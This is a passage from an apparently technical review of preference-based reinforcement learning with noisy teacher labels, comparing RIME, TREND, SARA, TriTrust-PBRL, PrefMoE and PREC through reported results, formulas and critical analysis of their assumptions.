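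|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 labels | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 | 230 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 labels | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 | 125 |
| Button Press, 10,000 labels | 100% | 92% | 39% | 80% | 18% |
| Hammer, 20,000 labels | 47% | 41% | 2% | 59% | 16% |

RIME performed well at an error rate of 0.2, but its scores fell sharply at 0.3 unless it had more labels. With the basic label budget, it did no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped and worse than PEBBLE on Hammer. A small budget gives the reward model few chances to recover from the filter's early mistakes.

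RIME still used its labels more efficiently than PEBBLE in most conditions. RIME with the basic label budget beat PEBBLE with twice as many labels in five of six comparisons, which covered Walker, Quadruped and Button Press at error rates of 0.2 and 0.3. On Walker, RIME with 1,000 labels at an error rate of 0.3 scored about the same as PEBBLE with 500 labels at an error rate of 0.1.

Extra labels helped less at higher error rates. These rates matter in practice because the student annotators in Cheng and colleagues' human test made errors nearly 40% of the time. At ε = 0.4, increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 10,000 raised RIME's score on Walker only from 498 to 555. At ε = 0.5, where the labels carry no information about the task, RIME still scored 217 with 10,000 labels, so its score of 164 at ε = 0.45 with 1,000 labels is not evidence that it learned anything from the teacher.

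RIME also has several settings to tune: the fixed and minimum weights in the threshold formula, two settings that control how the early tolerance declines, and the flipping threshold. Cheng and colleagues kept most of them the same on every task, but found that Walker was sensitive to the tolerance settings. A poor choice can be worse than no filter. On Walker at ε = 0.3, the five fixed thresholds they tried gave returns between 98 and 468, all below the 483 that the warm start achieved alone. Researchers can tune these settings against the true reward in a simulator, but with a human teacher they have no true reward to check against, and every new trial may require more labels.

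### Runs by other groups

Other researchers have used RIME as a baseline, though often in modified form. Huang and colleagues added expert demonstrations to it, and *PrefMoE* (2026) adapted it to a fixed set of labels collected in advance, so neither version is a direct check of the original scores.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* is a closer check because it includes runs with uniform noise. At an error rate of 0.3, RIME again beat PEBBLE clearly on Quadruped (313 to 130) and on all three robot-arm tasks, but barely on Cheetah (473 to 466). On Walker, however, RIME scored 363 and PEBBLE 535, whereas Cheng and colleagues had reported 741 for RIME and 431 for PEBBLE.

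PEBBLE's lead in the new Walker runs could be due to chance, since each average covers five runs with a wide spread. RIME's drop from 741 to 363 is harder to explain by chance and probably reflects a difference in the code or settings. Cheng and colleagues examined RIME's settings on Walker in particular, so its advantage there may depend on details that differ in another laboratory's setup.

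## TREND: three reward models and a few demonstrations

In RIME, the reward networks filter their own training labels. TREND, which Huang and colleagues presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025, trains three reward models, each on labels that another model selected. It also gives the agent one to three expert demonstrations of the task. With 40% of the labels reversed, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on three robot-arm tasks. The demonstrations make this result harder to interpret, because they provide correct information that doesn't come from the teacher's answers.

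### A ring of three models

TREND builds on PEBBLE, which already has three reward networks but trains them all on every label. TREND handles each batch of labels as follows.

1. Each model computes its loss on every label in the batch.
2. Each model selects the 60% of labels with the smallest losses.
3. Model 1 passes its selection to model 2, model 2 passes its own to model 3, and model 3 passes its own to model 1.
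4. Each model trains on the labels it received and ignores the rest of the batch.

TREND uses small-loss selection with a fixed share instead of RIME's moving threshold, and it never flips a label. Every batch therefore provides the same amount of training data, however many errors it contains. At an error rate of 40%, a batch of 100 labels will sometimes contain 45 errors. Only 55 labels are correct in that case, so at least 5 of the 60 selected must be wrong.

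Having a peer select each model's training data is meant to reduce the risk of self-confirmation found in RIME. Suppose model 1 has memorised a wrong label and assigns it a probability of 95%, while models 2 and 3 assign it 20%. The label's loss is 0.05 for model 1 and 1.61 for the other two. If model 1 selected its own training data, it would keep the label and continue to fit it. In the ring, model 3 selects for model 1, and a loss of 1.61 probably puts the label among the 40% that model 3 leaves out. Model 1 then stops training on the wrong label, and correct labels on similar pairs can gradually reverse what it learned from it.

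However, model 1 still passes the wrong label to model 2, where it produces a loss gradient of 0.80. If this happens often enough, model 2 will memorise the label too and pass it to model 3, which can return it to model 1. The ring lengthens this feedback loop but does not remove it. It also does not help when all three models make the same mistake from the start.

Huang and colleagues chose three models partly because PEBBLE and RIME use three, and partly because an odd number avoids ties and gives a majority. The second reason doesn't fit their design, since each model accepts the selection of a single peer and the models never vote.

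### Co-teaching and what keeps the models different

The idea comes from image classification. In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) trained two networks that selected small-loss examples for each other. They compared this to students marking exam papers, where a classmate would catch mistakes that people overlook in their own work. They also expected the receiving network to resist some of the errors passed to it, because networks are slow to memorise exceptions.

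On handwritten digits, Han and colleagues compared plain training with co-teaching and with MentorNet, a method that in the version they used selects small-loss examples without a peer. These are the accuracies on test images with correct labels:

| Wrong labels in training | Plain training | Self-selection (MentorNet) | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all other digits | 94.1% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
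| 50%, spread over all other digits | 66.1% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| 45%, always the same wrong digit | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |

Most of the improvement came from small-loss selection. Peer selection added about one point or less when the errors were spread over many digits, but nearly seven points when each digit had one particular wrong label. Preference labels are closer to the last case because a comparison has only one wrong answer, so peer selection may help more in PbRL than it did in the first two rows.

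Peer selection can help only while the models differ. If all three give every label the same loss, they select the same labels, so passing the selections round the ring changes nothing. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, found that co-teaching drifts towards this state. They trained pairs of small networks on the digits ten times and measured the distance between each pair's predictions. The distance shrank steadily until co-teaching was in effect self-selection. They kept the networks different by training only on examples where the two predicted different answers.

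TREND does not include this remedy. Huang and colleagues give the three models different starting weights and show them the labels in different orders, which they say prevents the models from becoming alike. Yu and colleagues' networks also had different starting weights but still became alike. TREND's disagreement sampling may offer some protection, because each new session brings pairs on which the models still differ, whereas an image classifier sees the same pictures throughout. Huang and colleagues do not report how different their models remain.

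### What the selection removes

On Hammer, Huang and colleagues measured how many of the selected labels were correct. When 40% of all labels were wrong, about 80% of the selected ones were correct. Out of 100 labels, 60 of them correct, TREND would keep about 48 correct labels and 12 wrong ones. It would leave out about 28 of the 40 wrong labels (70%) and 12 of the 60 correct ones (20%).

TREND gains less accuracy from leaving out labels when the teacher makes fewer mistakes. An earlier version of Huang and colleagues' paper gives the increase in the share of correct labels at each error rate, from 13.3 percentage points when 20% of labels are wrong to 18.8 when 40% are. At 20%, the correct share therefore rises from 80% to about 93%. Of every 100 labels, TREND keeps about 56 right and 4 wrong ones, and leaves out about 24 right and 16 wrong ones.

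Multiplying the number of noisy labels by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is their error rate, gives the equivalent number of error-free labels. When the teacher's error rate is 40%, 100 unfiltered labels are equivalent to only 4 error-free ones, while the 60 selected labels are equivalent to about 22. At 20%, selection raises the equivalent number only from 36 to about 45. At 10%, the 100 labels are equivalent to 64 error-free ones, so selecting 60 would lose information even if all 60 were correct.

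These figures probably overstate the filter's benefit. The formula treats errors as random, but the wrong labels that pass the filter are the ones that agree with a model's existing predictions, so they are more likely to push the reward in a consistent direction. However, filtering leaves fewer errors for the networks to memorise, and the formula doesn't include this benefit.

The best share of labels to keep depends on the error rate. With a 40% error rate on Hammer, Huang and colleagues tried keeping 50%, 55%, 60% and 65%. The results were fairly stable, but performance could fall at either end of the range, probably because the models received too many errors or too few labels. They recommend matching the share to the estimated proportion of correct labels. Their own setting of 60% matches a 40% error rate, so TREND had the right value in the hardest test.

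The earlier version lists the selection rate as 0.4, although it tests the same four values from 50% to 65%. The 0.4 may be a misprint or refer to the share left out.

A real teacher's error rate is unknown. Han and colleagues use the known noise level to decide how many labels to keep, and suggest estimating it from a separate validation set when it isn't known. For a robot, that would mean paying someone reliable to check a sample of the comparisons. Yu and colleagues advise keeping fewer labels than the estimate implies, for example 60% when about 30% seem to be wrong. That advice suits image collections with tens of thousands of labels better than PbRL, where every discarded comparison wastes part of a small labeling budget.

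Co-teaching also phases its filter in. Han and colleagues keep all the examples at first and reduce the share over ten passes through the data:

$$R(T) = 1 - \varepsilon \cdot \min\left(\frac{T}{10},\, 1\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of the current pass. TREND uses its rate of 60% throughout. An untrained reward model predicts close to 50% on every pair, so its first selections are nearly random and discard right and wrong labels alike.

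### A few demonstrations

TREND's demonstrations are recordings of an expert completing the task, with the state and action at each step. Huang and colleagues use one demonstration for Button Press, two for Drawer Open and three for Hammer.

The demonstrations first replace PEBBLE's exploration phase. Instead of seeking novelty, the agent learns by behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to produce the expert's action in each recorded state. By the first labelling session, the arm already moves roughly towards the button or drawer, so the teacher compares behaviour that matters for the task. Huang and colleagues found this much more effective than exploring for novelty.

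The demonstrations then stay in use while the agent trains on the learned reward. Each batch of experience for the policy takes some of its steps from the demonstrations and the rest from the replay buffer. The demonstrations' share starts at 50% and falls to 25% over the first 50,000 steps of training runs that last one or two million. The policy minimises

$$L = L_{\text{SAC}} + \lambda\, \lVert \pi(s) - a \rVert^2,$$

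where $L_{\text{SAC}}$ is the usual SAC loss on the agent's own experience, $\pi(s)$ is the action the policy chooses in a demonstrated state, and $a$ is the expert's action. The weight $\lambda$ is 4. Whatever reward the comparisons produce, the second term pulls the policy back towards the expert's actions, which limits how far a wrong reward can lead it astray.

That pull applies only in states like those in the demonstrations. Each episode starts in a random state, so one demonstration covers few of the states the arm will encounter. In the others, the policy depends on the reward model. The demonstrations don't supply the reward model with any correct comparisons and affect it only indirectly, by changing which clips the teacher sees.

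### Tests with reversed labels

Huang and colleagues tested TREND on Button Press, Drawer Open and Hammer with 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels reversed at random, with five runs per condition. They compared it with PEBBLE and RIME, each with and without the same demonstrations, and with behaviour cloning alone. TREND did best on every task at every error rate. At 40%, it beat the methods given the same demonstrations by nearly 40 percentage points on Button Press, 60 on Drawer Open and 70 on Hammer. These figures are approximate because most of the results appear only as learning curves.

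The comparison with RIME may have favoured TREND. Huang and colleagues say they added the demonstrations to RIME in the same way as to TREND. If behaviour cloning also replaced RIME's exploration phase, RIME lost its warm start. TREND also had a selection rate that happened to match the error rate, and RIME had no equivalent.

On Button Press at 40%, they also tested the two parts of TREND separately:

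| Parts in use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither (PEBBLE) | Near zero |
| Peer selection only | About 40% |
| One demonstration only | Above zero, but well below the full method |
| Both (TREND) | About 90% |

The demonstration added about 50 points to peer selection. TREND led the other methods given the same demonstration by nearly 40 points, which implies that the best of them reached about 50%. Peer selection therefore added at least nearly 40 points to PEBBLE with a demonstration, so the two parts contribute roughly equally on this task. TREND's larger leads on Drawer Open and Hammer suggest that demonstrations achieved little without peer selection, but Huang and colleagues did not report peer selection without demonstrations on those tasks.

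TREND also compared peer selection with self-selection, in which each model trains on the small-loss labels it picks for itself, on Hammer at a 40% error rate. Peer selection did better, and self-selection still beat PEBBLE. This is the most direct evidence for the ring, but it covers one task at one error rate. The measurement of correct labels compared peer selection only with no selection, so it does not show whether peers choose more accurately than a model choosing for itself.

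### Gemini as the teacher

Huang and colleagues also replaced the simulated teacher with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google. They followed the method of *RL-VLM-F* (2024), which makes each comparison in two stages. The program first shows the model two images and has it describe how well each one achieves the goal. It then includes this description in a second prompt, which asks which image is better or whether there is no clear difference. The program discards the pair if the model answers that there is no clear difference.

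On Drawer Open, 60.7% of Gemini's answers were correct, 36.4% were wrong and 2.9% expressed no preference. Discarding the pairs with no preference left an error rate of 37.5% in the training data. *RL-VLM-F*, which has no filter, succeeded about 20% of the time with these labels and about 40% with one demonstration added. TREND reached about 90%.

Part of this lead could come from an extra demonstration, since TREND normally uses two for Drawer Open and Huang and colleagues describe the comparison method as having one. The 20% is lower than *RL-VLM-F*'s result in the original tests, where it matched an agent trained on error-free comparisons on this task. Huang and colleagues explain that the original code used a fixed starting position, whereas they varied the positions of the arm and the goal. The original tests also used a different Gemini model, and the simulator made the robot arm transparent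 so that the model could focus on the drawer.

Gemini's errors probably do not resemble random flips. *RL-VLM-F* found that its vision-language models were more accurate when two images differed more in task progress, and in later trials Qwen models also made most of their errors on pairs of similar images. Errors on such pairs do less harm, so the 37.5% wrong labels from Gemini may have been easier for TREND to overcome than 40% random flips.

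On Hammer and Button Press, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, and both TREND and the unfiltered method performed poorly. Although Button Press is the easiest of the three tasks for the arm to perform, it is evidently not the easiest for a model to judge from pictures. Huang and colleagues say possible causes include the unfamiliar look of simulated scenes, the difficulty of following events over time and the choice of camera angle.

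Newer models may avoid this limit on some tasks. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several on 100 image pairs per task, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an error rate below 30% on every task, well within the range where TREND worked with random flips.

### Robustness or extra information

TREND's results with Gemini help to separate the effect of its demonstrations from that of its method for handling wrong labels. When half the labels are wrong, only the demonstrations provide useful information. TREND struggled in that situation, so the demonstrations alone do not solve the tasks. TREND also outperformed PEBBLE and RIME when they had the same demonstrations, which shows that it learns more from error-filled labels than they do. But its headline success rates depend on both the demonstrations and the method. For someone with a careless teacher and no expert, the relevant figure is the 40% success rate on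 Button Press.

Unlike methods that use only comparisons, TREND needs someone who can demonstrate the task, and few people could show a four-legged robot how to walk. All of TREND's tests used a robot arm, so its value for locomotion is unknown.

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, took their correct information from people's comparisons rather than demonstrations, which they argue are expensive to collect and may not match the robot's surroundings. They apply RIME's two thresholds to labels from a vision-language model. RIME would drop the labels that fall between the thresholds, but their program sends some of those pairs to a person. On five robot-arm tasks, their success rates were similar to or better than those of existing PbRL methods, with up to half as many human labels. The method still needs a reliable person, though only to recognise good behaviour.

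No other group appears to have checked TREND's results. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* left TREND out of its comparison because it had no public code. The code still did not appear to be public by the spring of 2026. Huang's publication list links to code for most of the other papers but not for TREND, and Huang and colleagues' project page has no code link either.

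## SARA, trust weights and mixtures: robust methods that do not filter single labels

RIME and TREND check each label and drop those that look wrong. Other methods keep every label and change how the learner uses it. SARA replaces the pairwise loss so that no single comparison can have a large effect on the reward. TriTrust-PBRL keeps the pairwise loss but learns a trust weight for each teacher. PrefMoE and PREC fit several reward functions to labels from many people. When teachers disagree, someone may have made a mistake or they may want different things, and the comparisons alone may not show which.

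### SARA: reward as similarity

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) presents SARA, a method that does not use the Bradley–Terry model. SARA puts the winning clip of each labelled pair into a preferred set and the losing clip into a non-preferred set. If the pair is a tie, both clips go into both sets. SARA then trains an encoder, a neural network that turns its input into a vector, to tell the two sets apart.

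1. A first transformer (a network that learns which parts of its input to weigh most) turns each clip into a vector.
2. The program divides each set at random into two subsets.
3. A second transformer turns each subset into a single vector. This gives two preferred vectors, $z_p^1$ and $z_p^2$, and two non-preferred ones, $z_n^1$ and $z_n^2$.
4. Training pulls vectors from the same set together and pushes vectors from different sets apart.

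SARA measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. The loss for the first preferred vector is

$$L(z_p^1) = -\ln \frac{e^{\cos(z_p^1, z_p^2)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(z_p^1, z_p^2)/\tau} + e^{\cos(z_p^1, z_n^1)/\tau} + e^{\cos(z_p^1, z_n^2)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed constant. The loss falls as the two preferred vectors align and as the non-preferred ones turn away. The program draws new subsets in every pass through the data.

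After training, the encoder turns the whole preferred set into one fixed vector, $z_p^*$. The reward at time $t$ is $\cos(z_t, z_p^*)$, where $z_t$ is the vector for the agent's behaviour up to that time, so the reward is higher when that behaviour is more similar to the preferred set as a whole.

### Why one wrong label matters less

Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a label that contradicts a confident prediction produces a gradient many times larger than a label that agrees with it. SARA's loss has no term for an individual pair, so a wrong label puts one bad clip into the preferred set and one good clip into the non-preferred set, each among hundreds of others. Rajaram and colleagues argue that the transformers also learn to give such clips little weight, because they share few features with the rest of their set. In a plot of the vectors for a one-legged hopping robot, some clips had a preferred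 label but a low true reward, and these lay far from $z_p^*$.

Splitting up the pairs has a cost even when the teacher never errs. The better of two falls goes into the preferred set, and the worse of two fine strides goes into the other. Suppose the program pairs clips at random, and a clip is better than a share $u$ of the others. With an error-free teacher, it wins a share $u$ of its comparisons. With uniform noise at rate $\varepsilon$, its chance of landing in the preferred set is

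$$u(1-\varepsilon) + (1-u)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,u.$$

This chance rises with $u$ at any error rate below 50%, so better clips are still more likely to end up in the preferred set, but errors weaken the contrast between the sets. A clip better than 90% of the others has a 90% chance of ending up there with no errors, 74% at ε = 0.2 and 58% at ε = 0.4. For a clip better than only 10% of the others, the chances are 10%, 26% and 42%. SARA has to handle misplaced clips even when every label is correct, and wrong labels add more of the same kind. The drawback is that it loses the fine distinctions that correct comparisons contain.

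### SARA's results with flipped labels

Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA offline, so the agent learned from recordings and never acted in the simulator during training. They used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot behaviour, with 100 to 500 human-labelled pairs per dataset. They then flipped 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels that weren't ties, on top of any mistakes people had already made. If people were wrong 10% of the time, for example, a 20% flip rate would make 26% of the labels wrong, because some flips would correct mistakes.

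They compared SARA with three methods:

- **Preference Transformer (PT)** uses a transformer as its reward model and trains it with the Bradley–Terry loss.
- **PT + ADT** also drops up to 30% of the labels, starting with the largest losses.
- **DPPO** learns a policy from the preferences without a reward model.

These scores are averages over six datasets, with eight runs per dataset. Four datasets have walking or hopping robots, and two have a robot arm in a kitchen. A score of 100 is roughly an expert's performance.

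| Labels flipped | PT | PT + ADT | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77 | 75 | 70 | 78 |
| 10% | 77 | 74 | 68 | 78 |
| 20% | 67 | 71 | 55 | 78 |
| 40% | 61 | 64 | 52 | 71 |

SARA had almost no lead over PT at the two lower rates. At 20%, PT lost ten points and SARA lost none. The largest differences were on the hopper. On recordings from its training, PT fell from 74 to 50 when 20% of the labels were wrong, while SARA fell only from 85 to 83. On one of the walker datasets, all four methods scored about 109 at flip rates up to 20%, so the labels hardly mattered there.

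Single results vary a great deal. On the hopper's expert recordings, DPPO scored 108 with no flipped labels, 29 with 20% flipped and 55 with 40% flipped. SARA scored 80 with no flips, with a standard deviation of 48. Rajaram and colleagues compared the methods on 24 combinations of dataset and flip rate and found SARA ahead of PT in 16 and ahead of each of the other two in 18. Their statistical test gave p-values below 0.01, but these overstate the evidence for SARA's lead because the test treats the 24 results as independent, although each dataset's four results come from the same recordings.

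SARA's rewards also correlated better with the true rewards than PT's did at every flip rate, but this did not always produce a better agent. On the hopper's expert recordings with no flips, SARA's rewards had a correlation of 0.55 and PT's −0.09, yet SARA's agent scored 80 and PT's scored 90.

To check whether the set encoding was responsible, Rajaram and colleagues compared single clips instead of sets and then trained a Bradley–Terry reward on the resulting vectors. With 20% of labels flipped, the score fell from 83 to 64 on the hopper's training recordings and from 76 to 57 on the walker's. Scores on the expert recordings changed little. This test removes the set encoding and restores the Bradley–Terry loss at the same time, so the drop could come from either change.

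Offline tests also leave out the feedback loop in which wrong labels change the clips the teacher sees next. Online, SARA would need a new $z_p^*$ as the agent improved, since clips that won early comparisons would soon be poor examples. Rajaram and colleagues leave the online version to future work.

### A changed loss can also amplify errors

Changing the loss does not by itself make a method robust. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a cost for unsafe behaviour from comparisons and from labels that mark single clips as safe or unsafe. The agent must keep its expected cost below a threshold, so the size of the cost matters as well as the ranking. They argue that the Bradley–Terry model underestimates rare disasters, in which one collision leads to several more. They therefore add a dead zone of width $\delta$ above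 the threshold. With the threshold at 0, a clip labelled unsafe must have an estimated cost above $\delta$ before its loss becomes small. If $\delta = 2$ and the estimated cost is 2, the gradient of an unsafe label is 0.50, compared with 0.12 without the dead zone. The dead zone also increases the gradient when the label is wrong. A safe clip with an estimated cost of −1 and a mistaken unsafe label has a gradient of 0.95 instead of 0.73, and training keeps raising its estimated cost until it has crossed the dead zone.

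### A teacher who is usually wrong

None of these methods keeps track of who gave which label. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do so with TriTrust-PBRL (TTP), which adds one number per teacher to PEBBLE. TTP takes the Bradley–Terry formula and multiplies $d$, the difference between the summed rewards of clips A and B, by a trust value $\alpha_k$ for teacher $k$:

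$$P_k[A \succ B] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k d}}.$$

This has the same form as the Stoc teacher's rationality constant in B-Pref, but TTP learns the value from the labels and lets it fall below zero. At $\alpha_k = 0$ the formula gives 50% for every pair, so the labels have no effect on the reward. A negative value reverses the preference, because

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha d}} = 1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha d}}.$$

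A teacher with trust −1 therefore picks A as often as a teacher with trust 1 picks B. A label from the first teacher gives the same loss as the opposite label from the second, so a negative trust value flips the label automatically.

For a pair with $d = 2.2$, a reliable teacher with trust 1 picks the better clip 90% of the time, and a contrary teacher with trust −1 picks it 10% of the time. If clips A and B are equally likely to be better before the teacher answers, then "B" from the reliable teacher means that B is better with 90% probability, and "B" from the contrary teacher means that A is better with 90% probability. Each answer therefore gives 0.53 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a perfect answer and 0 for a coin toss.

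The formula $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ converts noisy labels into an equivalent number of error-free ones. It gives the same result, because squaring removes the sign. The table also lists the trust value that fits each error rate for pairs with $d = 1$.

| Error rate | Best-fitting trust at $d = 1$ | 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 64 error-free labels |
| 30% | 0.85 | 16 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
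| 70% | −0.85 | 16 |
| 90% | −2.20 | 64 |

A teacher who guesses is the least useful. A filter that removed all of the 90% teacher's labels would discard as much information as one that removed all of the 10% teacher's.

A single trust value assumes that the teacher's answers become more consistent as the gap between the clips grows. It does not quite fit a contrary version of B-Pref's Mistake teacher, who would be wrong on 90% of pairs however clear they were. For that teacher, the better formula is

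$$P_k[A \succ B] = q_k\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} + (1-q_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{d}},$$

where $q_k$ is the chance that the teacher reports the preference correctly. The values 0.1 and 0.9 again give mirror images of each other. In a test on Walker, this formula learned more slowly than TTP. Its return levelled off at about 850, against 950 for TTP, and dropped to roughly 700 near the end of training. But Hosseini and colleagues had generated the labels with TTP's own formula, so the test favoured TTP.

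### What fixes the sign

The learner estimates each trust value while it is still learning the reward. If the reward model scores A 2 points higher than B, the gradient of the loss with respect to a teacher's trust is (p − y) × 2, where p is the predicted probability that the teacher answers "A" and y is the label (1 for A, 0 for B). At a trust of 0, p is 0.5, so the gradient is −1 if the teacher answers "A", which raises the trust, and +1 if the teacher answers "B", which lowers it. A teacher who guesses gives both answers equally often, so the trust stays near zero.

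Every step depends on the reward model ranking behaviours correctly. If its ranking is reversed, the same calculation lowers trust in the good teachers and raises trust in the contrary one, and an agent trained on that reward would pursue the worst behaviour it could find. This mistake can't be detected from the labels, because changing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the products $\alpha_k d$ unchanged, so both versions predict every label equally well.

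TTP determines the sign of the reward through its initialization. Hosseini and colleagues set the last layer of the reward model to zero, so that every gap starts at 0, and give all teachers the same positive trust. The first training steps are then an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit in which each teacher counts equally, so the majority determines the sign. With three reliable teachers and one contrary teacher, the reward starts off in the right direction, and the trust values then separate.

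Results on artificial data, with no robot, were consistent with this. TTP found the correct sign in all 200 runs with three reliable teachers and one contrary one, but in none with one reliable teacher and three contrary ones. Hosseini and colleagues also tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, guessing and contrary teachers in a group of ten. TTP was right in about 99% of runs whenever the reliable teachers outnumbered the contrary ones, and close to chance when the numbers were equal.

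TTP's reward needs to start at or near zero. With a large random starting reward, TTP found the correct sign in only 36% of runs with three reliable teachers and one contrary one, while small starting gaps did little harm. This would make TTP hard to combine with RIME's warm start, which gives the reward model large gaps before the first label arrives, so the sign might depend on novelty rather than on the majority of teachers.

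### Agents trained with a contrary teacher

Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots with four teachers, each of whom labelled different pairs. With three reliable teachers and one contrary one, TTP succeeded about 85% of the time on Sweep Into, RIME succeeded roughly half as often, and PEBBLE's success rate stayed near zero. On Cheetah, TTP's return was about 800, and RIME, again the best of the other methods, reached 570. The gaps narrowed when a guessing teacher replaced the contrary one. This change cut the share of wrong labels on clear pairs from about 25% to 12.5%, which made the task easier for the other methods.

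On Walker, with 500 comparisons from two reliable teachers and three guessing ones, TTP's average return was 263. Replacing one guessing teacher with a contrary one raised it to 533. The table of error rates predicts an increase, but each figure comes from only five runs, and the contrary teacher did not help in one of the four tests of this kind.

Unlike RIME, TTP is given the identity of the teacher behind each label. It also needs each teacher to behave consistently. When the contrary teacher reversed its answers only half the time, TTP's trust in it settled near zero, and its labels were effectively ignored. A person might be consistently contrary after misreading the instructions or confusing two keys, but all the teachers were programs, so the experiments did not measure how often that happens.

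### A hundred careless annotators

An earlier method handled many teachers without estimating each one's reliability. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, simulated 100 annotators per task. Each had a random combination of B-Pref's faults, including a flip probability between 0 and 20% and a discount factor between 0.8 and 1. Despite the title, the annotators all judged by the same true reward and differed in how careless and short-sighted they were.

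The method changes PEBBLE's reward networks so that each one first turns a state and action into a probability distribution over a hidden vector. A strong penalty keeps that distribution close to one fixed bell curve, which limits how much the hidden vector can reveal about the input and should make individual labels harder to memorise. The method then gives more weight to networks that depart further from the bell curve, on the reasoning that a network with no information about an input stays close to it. If three networks depart by 3, 2 and 1, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. A large departure could also come from a memorised error, but on Walker this weighting gave steadier training than a plain average.

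With these annotators, PEBBLE's return on Walker fell to about half its return with an error-free teacher, and the new method recovered nearly all of the lost return. The penalty had to be far stronger than usual. On Cheetah, the return was about 200 with a penalty weight of 1, about 400 with a weight of 10, and nearly 600 with a weight of 100.

Cheng and colleagues later pointed out that this method had needed about 100 times as many labels as RIME. In theory, 25 times as many labels are enough to make up for a 40% error rate, so Xue and colleagues had far more than they needed to offset their annotators' errors. PEBBLE still did badly with the same annotators, which suggests that the changes to the reward networks helped. However, the results are weak evidence of how the method would do with the 1,000 labels that RIME receives on Walker.

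### Several reward functions instead of one

Annotators disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers, and a single reward model has to average these conflicts. *PrefMoE* instead trains four reward networks and a router, which uses the content of each clip to set how much each network contributes to its reward. The tests were offline, and the locomotion labels came from 100 human annotators. On six locomotion datasets, the mixture of four networks scored 84 on average, compared with 77 for the same design with a single network and 67 for an offline version of RIME.

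The researchers then flipped more labels. For every additional 10% of flips, the mixture lost about 3.4 points, the single network 6.8 and the offline RIME, which filters labels and had started lower, 2.5. At 30% extra flips, RIME was about three points ahead of the single network but still 14 points behind the mixture.

*PrefMoE* also argues that RIME's filter can mistake ambiguity for error and discard useful labels. The paper's scores support this only weakly. Compared with a similar reward model without a filter, the offline RIME did worse on three of five Meta-World tasks, but the averages were nearly equal, at 62.5% and 62.7%.

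The mixture is less suited to differences of taste than its design suggests. The router's input is the clip, without the annotator's identity, so the combined model still gives each clip one reward. If half the annotators prefer a fast run and the other half a slow one, the best it can do is predict 50% for that pair. It can weigh speed differently in different kinds of clip, which a simple model cannot, but it doesn't identify the two groups of annotators. However, the researchers found that its lead over the single network was negligible with 10 annotators and much larger with 100, which suggests that it handles varied labels better.

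PREC, the method of Kim and colleagues, does look for groups of people. It first trains an encoder on the recordings without any labels, so that wrong labels cannot affect it. It then starts with a chosen number of reward models and alternates between assigning each user to the model that best predicts all of that user's labels and retraining each model mainly on its assigned users' labels. A small share of everyone else's labels also counts, which stops a model with few users from fitting their labels too closely. Finally, PREC trains one policy for each group.

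Kim and colleagues tested it with 30 simulated users whose preferences differed. For the hopper and the walker, each user had personal weights for energy efficiency, steady posture and a regular gait. Depending on the robot, each user labelled 50 or 100 single clips as good or bad. The random mixture of B-Pref's five faults changed 16% of the labels at the milder noise level and 28% at the harsher one.

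They scored the policies by average user satisfaction, the satisfaction of the worst-off 30%, and a measure that combines the two concerns. With three or five groups and no errors, PREC beat the other methods on every robot and measure, and its lead largely persisted at both noise levels. The other methods included one reward model for everyone, a separate model for each user, and the method of Xue and colleagues. The last tended to do better than the single reward model but worse than PREC, because it still produces one policy for people with different wishes.

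### Error or a difference of taste

PREC can separate random errors from differences of taste in its tests because random errors make a user's labels harder to predict for every reward model, while a difference of taste makes them harder for one model and easier for another. Suppose one group's model gives each of a user's 50 labels a probability of 0.7, and another's gives each 0.6. The combined odds are $(0.7/0.6)^{50}$, or more than 2,000 to 1 in favour of the first group, although neither model predicts any single label well.

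This reasoning fails when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose one teacher shares the task's true reward but reverses the answer on a particular set of pairs, while another never errs but has a different reward that ranks exactly those pairs the other way. Both give the same answer to every question, so no method that learns only from comparisons can tell them apart, however many comparisons it uses. For example, B-Pref can treat its Myopic teacher's labels as mistakes only because the experimenters know the true reward. The same labels would be perfectly correct for a teacher who cares most about how a clip ends.

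Kim and colleagues' test avoided this problem because every noisy user had the same mixture of faults, picked afresh for each label, so no user was consistently short-sighted. If ten of the 30 had been, PREC might well have given them their own group and policy.

TTP has the opposite difficulty, because it measures everyone against one shared reward. Suppose three teachers want the walker to go fast and a fourth wants it to go slowly, and the program shows them only clips that differ in speed. The fourth teacher's trust turns negative, so every vote for a slow walk counts as a vote for a fast one. With more varied clips, the fourth teacher would agree with the others that walking beats falling. If they agreed on 70% of the pairs, the fourth teacher would probably get a modest positive trust value, much like a careless teacher with a 30% error rate. Hosseini and colleagues suggest letting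 trust vary with the situation, which could distinguish the teacher who prefers slow walking from the careless one, but that preference would still count as a fault.

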